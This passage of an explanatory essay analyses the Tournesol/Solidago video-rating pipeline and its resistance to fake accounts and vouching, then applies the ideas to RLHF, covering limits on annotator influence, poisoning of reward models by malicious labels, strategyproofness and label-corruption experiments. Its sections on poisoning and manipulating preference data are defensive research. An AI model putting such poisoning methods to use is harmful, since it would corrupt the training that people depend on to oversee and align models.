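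Scores based on comparisons still need a common scale. Comparisons only measure the gaps between videos, so the pull towards zero makes each user's scores add up to zero. Someone who compares ten excellent videos gets the same average score as someone who compares ten terrible ones. The same problem can arise within one account if a user compares two good videos with each other and two bad ones with each other, but never a good one with a bad one. Each pair is then centred on zero, so the better bad video can score higher than the worse good one.

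### Adding direct ratings

Direct ratings could supply some of the missing information. *The Benefits of Diversity* (Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues, 2026) combines ratings and comparisons in a model called SCoRa. The model treats a rating as a comparison between the video and an imaginary item whose score marks the border between favourable and unfavourable. It learns this border from the data, along with the videos' scores. A user who has compared only excellent videos could therefore show with a few ratings that all of them are good.

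Ratings are quick to give, but they may not distinguish the best items, which often all get the highest mark. Comparisons can separate these items but take more effort, since the user must keep two videos in mind. Most of the earlier studies that Fageot and colleagues cite favour comparisons.

Fageot and colleagues simulated several methods of collecting judgments, giving each the same budget. A mixture of ratings and comparisons did better than either alone when the accuracy of the top scores mattered most and the comparisons went preferentially to the top items. This suits a recommender well, since a platform can use ratings, which take less effort, to find promising videos and then ask users to compare them. The advantage depends on that targeting, however, and on how much more effort a comparison takes than a rating. The simulations cannot measure this difference for people who have to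 watch whole videos.

SCoRa is also monotonic, and Fageot and colleagues prove that it is Lipschitz resilient. Their guarantee limits the effect of each *judgment*, but one person can submit many, so the later steps still have to limit each person's influence. The guarantee is also very loose at Tournesol's settings. With a prior standard deviation of 7 (the 7 in the formula above), its bound on how far one judgment can move the list of scores is at least 196 units, although a single comparison on its own produces a gap of at most 9.9.

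### How Solidago adapts Mehestan

Solidago puts users on a common scale with a modified Mehestan. The largest change is that it scales everyone against up to 100 of the most active users who have enough trust, instead of comparing every user with every other user. With 10,000 users, this reduces the number of pairs from about 50 million to about one million. It should also help with sparse votes, because very active users are more likely to have rated the same videos as a newcomer.

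Private ratings count half in this step too. Scores from the Bradley–Terry step can be much larger than Mehestan's normalized scores, and changing the multiplier that scales a user's scores moves the largest ones farthest. Solidago therefore also adjusts the limit on changes to this multiplier, using a measure of the user's scores that gives most weight to the large ones.

After Mehestan, Solidago shifts all the scores so that about 15 per cent of them are negative, then rescales them so that about 90 per cent lie within one unit of the centre. QrMed leaves the designer to choose where an unknown video should rank, and Solidago makes that choice through the shift. A video with no ratings scores zero, which is below most of the scores that users give, so it needs high scores from users to rise. Because most scores lie within one unit of the centre after the rescaling, an attack that moves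 a score by 0.3 has a large effect.

The choice of 100 reference users is harder to reconcile with the original guarantee, because the warning by Allouah and colleagues about reference items also applies to reference users. If the user ranked 101st makes one more comparison and overtakes the user ranked 100th, they immediately take that user's place as a reference user, with full weight. A single comparison can therefore make everyone's scale jump.

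One such replacement may do little harm, because it is equivalent to removing one voter and adding another, and the averages in Mehestan limit both effects. But one person might cause many replacements through vouching, which is a more serious problem. A user with a trust of 0.8 who vouches for twenty accounts raises each one's trust by about 0.026. If all twenty are very active and just below the required level of trust, they can all become reference users at once. The formula for trust limits the total trust that a voucher adds, but not how many accounts cross the threshold as a result, so limiting each step does not automatically limit the combined effect. Such an attack would need a lot of preparation.

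Mehestan divides a single limit on one person's influence among its internal steps, but Solidago's documentation lists a separate limit of 0.1 for each of four steps: Mehestan, the shift, the rescaling and the aggregation. Even if each step kept to its limit, one person's influence could add up to more than 0.1. The 0.3 in the fake-account example therefore covers only the direct effect of votes on a video, not changes to other people's scales.

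An earlier version of *Solidago*, titled *Tournesol* (2022), had "Security Guarantees" in its title and aimed to limit how much each person could affect the output, even with multiple accounts. *Solidago* is more cautious. It acknowledges in an appendix that the pipeline has no end-to-end security guarantee, and its resilience results apply only to parts of the system.

### Favouring videos that few people dislike

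For the final score, Solidago replaces the median in QrMed with the 20 per cent quantile, the value below which one fifth of the voting weight lies. A video therefore scores well only if few users dislike it, however much the others like it.

In its simplest form, the aggregation step finds the z that minimizes

z²/(2L) + Σ wₙ ℓ(z − θₙ),

where ℓ(u) is u if u is positive and |u|/4 if u is negative. In terms of the bead and spring, users whose scores are below the bead pull it down with one unit of force, while users whose scores are above it pull it up with only a quarter of a unit. Without the spring, the bead comes to rest where the weight above it is four times the weight below, which is the 20 per cent quantile.

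*Solidago* prints the two cases of this function the wrong way round. As printed, the function would give the 80 per cent quantile and favour videos that a few people love. The weights in the paper's proof give the 20 per cent quantile, which matches the paper's stated purpose and the software's default setting. The version above follows the proof, scaled so that a vote of weight 1 moves the result by at most L.

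The table shows the results of both rules at L = 0.1 for votes of 1 and −1. The fake accounts together have the largest weight that the voting-rights step allows them.

| Votes on one video | QrMed | Regularized 20% quantile |
|---|---|---|
| 10 trusted users say 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 9 say 1, one says −1 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| 8 say 1, two say −1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 10 say 1, fake accounts (weight 3) say −1 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
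| 100 say 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 80 say 1, 20 say −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 say 1, fake accounts (weight 12) say −1 | 1 | 1 |

Attackers can lower a video's score more easily than they can raise it, because a downward pull is four times as strong as an upward one. In the fourth row, fake accounts push a video's score below zero even though all ten trusted users like it. They can do this because the top-up gives them 3 of the 13 units of voting weight, which is more than a fifth. Once about 14 trusted users like a video, the fake accounts' share falls below a fifth and they can no longer push its score below zero.

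The same asymmetry gives organized minorities a near-veto. A group with slightly more than a fifth of the weight can give a video on a divisive subject a low rating, even if all its members are genuine and trusted. This near-veto makes sense for choosing videos to show to everyone, but much less sense for finding important work that a minority strongly resents.

Solidago finally converts each score z to 100z/√(1 + z²), which lies between −100 and 100. This keeps the order of the videos but compresses the extremes. Lowering z from 0 to −0.3 takes about 29 points off a video's final score, while lowering it from 2 to 1.7 takes off only about 3. The same attack therefore changes the final score of an obscure or divisive video much more than that of an established favourite.

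### Tests and use

*Solidago* tests the pipeline on simulated communities, with 100 random seeds for each setting. The simulations vary the share of trustworthy users and the engagement bias, which makes users' choice of videos depend on their preferences. Varying both is useful because attacks and biased video choices can distort scores in similar ways. As with the simulations of Mehestan, the results depend on how the simulated users behave, but a real attacker could search the open-source code for weak points, such as the threshold for reference users.

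By 2024 Tournesol had more than 10,000 users, who had made over 190,000 comparisons of 35,000 videos. That is an average of about 19 comparisons per user and, because each comparison involves two videos, about 11 per video, some of them by the same person. This participation is far below what Mehestan's theorem requires, even in the four-item example.

Tournesol was still active on 7 May 2026, when it updated its Firefox extension. The extension shows the platform's recommendations on YouTube's home page, even to people without a Tournesol account, and invites account holders to compare videos they have just watched.

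This use shows that the pipeline can run on a real platform with tens of thousands of videos. It is much weaker evidence that the ratings are good, since *Solidago* reports no systematic feedback from users. The numbers of users and comparisons don't measure security either, because a platform with no apparent attacks may have withstood some or may not yet have been a worthwhile target.

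## Applying the idea to human feedback for AI systems

Choosing what a language model should write is also a sparse voting problem, as Allouah and colleagues pointed out in the 2022 version of their paper. The items are all the texts a model could produce, and people can judge only a tiny share of them. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, a model could produce about 10⁹⁴ different texts of twenty pieces.

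The 2022 version also calls Mehestan "unfit" for sparsity this extreme. Mehestan gives zero to any item that nobody has rated, so almost every possible reply would get the same score. The introduction to the 2024 version drops the language-model argument and keeps applications such as recommendation, content moderation and surveys. Apparently no one has published a test of Mehestan on feedback for language models, so any comparison must be based on how the methods work.

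### How RLHF pools judgments

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgments of its outputs. Annotators usually see a prompt with two responses and pick the better one. The developer pools everyone's choices and uses them to train a reward model, typically a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. The language model then learns to write responses that score highly. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the choices.

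Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, which Tournesol uses in a generalized form. Training looks for scores r that make the sum of

−log σ(r(preferred response) − r(rejected response)), with σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)),

over all comparisons as small as possible. Nothing in this sum identifies the annotators. Someone who makes 1,000 comparisons contributes a hundred times as many terms as someone who makes ten, and there is no explicit limit on what one person can change.

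Each comparison pulls on the gap between the two scores with a force of at most 1, because the slope of its term never exceeds 1 in size. This is similar to QrMed, where each voter pulls with one unit of force. The pull is strongest when a choice contradicts the current scores. If response A is two units ahead of response B, a vote for B pulls with a force of 0.88, and another vote for A with only 0.12. But the formula has no regularization term, so if a pair has only one vote and nothing else holds its scores in place, the gap keeps growing for as long as training continues.

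On Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' comparisons, a few surprising votes can decide which model comes first. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two votes, 0.003 per cent of the total, replaced one version of GPT-4 with another at the top. In both votes, the version that gained the lead had lost to a much weaker model. The two leaders must have been almost tied, so the result does not show that two votes can move a score far. A limit on score changes would not have prevented the swap.

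### Which parts of Mehestan carry over

Mehestan relies on four things that RLHF usually lacks.

| Mehestan | Typical RLHF | Could a developer add it? |
|---|---|---|
| Identified voters | Training ignores who made each comparison | Yes, by recording who made it |
| Overlapping judgments | Often one annotator per pair | Yes, by giving everyone some of the same pairs |
| A separate score for each item | Shared parameters determine all scores | Only by giving up generalization |
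| A limit on one person's effect on each score | None | In some designs |

When training accounts for who made each comparison, it can limit each person's total effect instead of the effect of a single comparison. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) studies a closely related privacy problem. Earlier private RLHF methods mostly protect individual comparisons, and their protection weakens as a person contributes more of them. User-level privacy limits how much all of a person's data can change the result. The paper proves a lower bound on the resulting error, and this bound rises as the privacy requirement gets stricter.

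The main obstacle to using Mehestan for AI feedback is that its last step scores each item separately, so a vote on one item affects only that item's score. A reward model has to score responses that nobody has judged, so it uses the same parameters for all responses. As a result, a comparison of two recipes can change the score of a medical answer.

Part of the QrMed proof still holds if the reward model is linear, meaning it scores a response by a weighted sum of its features. If the features are bounded and training includes a quadratic penalty on the weights, each comparison can change the weights, and therefore every score, by only a limited amount. Capping the number of comparisons per person would then limit each person's total effect. The argument fails for neural networks because their training objective is not convex, so a small change in the data can lead training to a quite different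 solution.

*The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proves that if a model has enough parameters, a small share of malicious training examples can make training settle on any model the attackers choose, even when the algorithm clips each example's influence. The proof covers linear and logistic regression without the quadratic term. With 1 per cent malicious examples, about 1.7 million parameters are enough. The attackers in the paper control entire examples, but annotators usually control only the labels. Hoang expects attacks through labels alone to be much weaker in large models.

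Generalizing first and aggregating afterwards may work better. A developer could train a separate reward model on each annotator's comparisons, score every new response with all the models, and combine the scores with QrMed. Each person would add one unit of force, so the limit L would hold for every response, including those that nobody has judged. Scaling would also be easier because all the models could score the same reference responses, so simple normalization would be enough.

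This is the present author's suggestion and has not been tested. Its weakness is that few people make enough comparisons to train a good model of their preferences, and a model trained only on someone's judgments of recipes would still count as a full vote on medical advice.

Limiting how far someone can move each score does not directly limit how much they can change the language model's behavior. If the model always gives the highest-scoring response, a tiny change in scores can replace one response with another. Standard RLHF reduces this sensitivity by keeping the model close to its starting point. In the ideal solution, a response's probability is proportional to its starting probability times e^(score/β), where a larger β keeps the model closer to the start. Someone who can move each score by at most L can therefore change a response's probability by a factor of at most e^(2L/β). At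 L = 0.1, this factor is about 1.2 for β = 1 but 7.4 for β = 0.1.

### Favouring a response can lower its score

Because parameters are shared, a vote can also move a score in the wrong direction. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025), in *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, trained six Llama models with DPO and measured the scores of the preferred and rejected responses before and after each training step. The preferred response's score sometimes fell, and the rejected response's score sometimes rose.

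*Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models* (Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can happen even in a very simple linear model. Suppose that response A has the features (1, 0), B has (2, 0) and C has (0, 1). If a user prefers A to B, the model can fit this only by lowering the weight on the first feature. If that weight falls from 0 to −1, A's score falls from 0 to −1 and B's from 0 to −2. A now scores higher than B, as the user wanted, but lower than C, which was not part of the user's comparison.

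The gap between the two compared responses' scores is more reliable than the individual scores. Bareilles and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, adding a comparison with a very small weight to a fully trained model does not reduce the preferred response's lead over the rejected one. They think a similar guarantee for individual scores is highly unlikely in language models.

Giving every item its own score restores monotonicity but leaves items that nobody has compared at zero. Fageot and colleagues address this problem for items that fall into categories. A video's score can be the sum of a score for its channel and a score of its own, so a new video's score reflects what users think of its channel, and the model remains monotonic. It is much less clear what the categories would be for open-ended text.

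### Removing the incentive to lie

Even where votes move scores in the right direction, limiting people's influence does not stop them from gaining by misreporting their preferences. Suppose 100 voters score an item from 0 to 1 and the result is the mean. Nobody can change it by more than 0.01, but a voter who wants a result of 0.6 gains by reporting 1 if the mean would otherwise be well below 0.6. A dictator, by contrast, has no reason to lie but has unlimited influence. Limiting influence also differs from tolerating a fixed share of corrupted data, which, like a high breakdown point, does not protect topics that few people have judged.

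*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators' incentive to lie. In its setting, k identified annotators each compare n pairs. Each annotator values outcomes by a weighted sum of known features, and the developer wants the policy with the highest average value.

They give an example with two annotators, one who cares only about the first feature and one who cares only about the second. Option A has 0.5 of each feature, while option B has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. If both annotators are honest, A wins by a total of 1 to 0.75, and the first annotator gets 0.5. But if the first annotator pretends to dislike the second feature, the totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B, so B wins and the first annotator gets 0.75. In the worst case, a single liar can reduce the average value to almost nothing.

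Ensuring that annotators can't gain by lying can make the outcome much worse for them on average. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any method that ensures this (a strategyproof method) achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible average value. They prove this by turning elections into RLHF problems and applying the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. According to this theorem, if at least three options can win, a deterministic voting rule can be strategyproof only if one voter decides everything.

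They therefore propose Pessimistic Median of MLEs, an approximately strategyproof method that also requires that policies can adjust each feature independently. It estimates each annotator's weights separately and takes the median of each weight across annotators. Because the estimates are uncertain, it chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable weights compatible with the data. If each annotator's comparisons cover the possible policies well, the most anyone can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

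With d features, k annotators and n comparisons per annotator, the upper bound on the loss has one part proportional to √(d/k) and another proportional to k√(d/n). Adding annotators shrinks the first part but increases the second. If the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part constant, or eight times as many in total. The actual loss may be smaller than the bound. The results cover only linear rewards, and if annotators split into two equal camps, one person can still move the median from one camp to the other.

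In August 2026, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that ordinary pooled RLHF is strategyproof in the limiting case where annotators always choose the option they prefer. The result also assumes that preferences are linear and that the model faces the same mix of questions in training and in use. Under these assumptions, pooled RLHF has the same average effect on people's welfare as picking a random annotator for each question and following that person's choice. Annotators can't gain by lying, because voting for the option they like less only makes that option more likely.

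Real choices are noisy, which brings back the incentive to exaggerate. An annotator with a mild preference might pick the favoured option 60 per cent of the time, but picking it every time would push the model further towards that option.

The two papers are compatible. The method in the two-annotator example estimates how strongly people feel and adds up the results, so annotators can benefit from exaggerating. In the limiting case, choices show only which option each person prefers. The loss of welfare reappears in that case. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that following a random annotator can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best possible welfare, for example when a small group strongly prefers one option and a large majority slightly prefers another.

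This worst case did not arise in the four datasets of real choices, where the strategyproof method lost only a limited share of welfare. But in the dataset on language-model responses, with 2,387 annotators, pooled RLHF left some people worse off than a model that chose at random.

The limiting case also doesn't cap anyone's influence. An annotator who supplies 30 per cent of the labels on a question in effect determines 30 per cent of the model's answers to it, and one who supplies all the labels determines every answer.

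### How much bad data changes a trained model

Experiments with corrupted labels mostly measure how large a share of bad data a model can tolerate. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on about 160,000 comparisons after swapping the preferred and rejected responses in a randomly chosen 0 to 50 per cent of them.

The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved at 16 per cent corruption in the smaller model and at 33 per cent in the larger one. Accuracy was less sensitive to corruption. In the smaller model, 10 per cent corruption reduced accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points but reversed the model's ranking of the responses in 11 per cent of the test pairs.

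Random swaps shrink gaps even when the order stays the same, so the halved gap is less serious than it sounds. If 90 per cent of people prefer one response, the Bradley–Terry gap is 2.2. Randomly swapping 16 per cent of the labels reduces it to about 1.2, but the same response is still clearly ahead.

Wu also tested whether the reward models could pick good responses. Each model picked the best of up to 64 candidates for each of 200 prompts, and a reward model trained on the original labels scored the picks. The benefit of picking shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50 per cent, where the labels carry no information. But the scores that the corrupted models gave their own picks kept rising with the number of candidates, so a developer who watched only those scores would have seen no problem.

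*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports similar tolerance in an 8-billion-parameter model. The model performed close to normally when a quarter of the labels were random. When half were random, it scored 0.757 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 0.532 when all were random. Random labels are sometimes right by chance, so randomizing a share of the labels is milder than swapping the same share.

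Neither experiment measures how much damage one annotator can do. Random errors partly cancel out, but one person's errors may all be in the same direction. An annotator could supply less than 0.01 per cent of a dataset like Wu's and still make 15 of the 20 comparisons on a rare topic. Wu also found that the damage depended heavily on which labels were wrong, so a tolerable overall error rate is a poor guide to the worst case.

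### The case against a strict limit

A strict limit also reduces the influence of people who know more than the majority. Suppose twenty laypeople give a medical answer a score of 1, and three pharmacists notice a dangerous error and give it −1. With equal weights and L = 0.1, QrMed still returns 1. Giving each pharmacist ten times the weight would lower the score to −1, but somebody would have to decide who counts as an expert, and a dishonest expert could do ten times as much damage.

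The cap on items with few votes also slows learning. With L = 0.1, if only five annotators speak a language, they can move the score of a response in that language by at most 0.5, however good their judgment. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), which Guerraoui and Hoang co-wrote, describes a more general conflict between security and accuracy that worsens as models grow and users differ more.

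How strict the limit should be depends on who gives the feedback. A developer can check the identities of hired annotators and review their work, so a small team may need only a loose limit. A strict limit is easier to justify for feedback buttons open to the public, where fake accounts are as much of a problem as on Tournesol.
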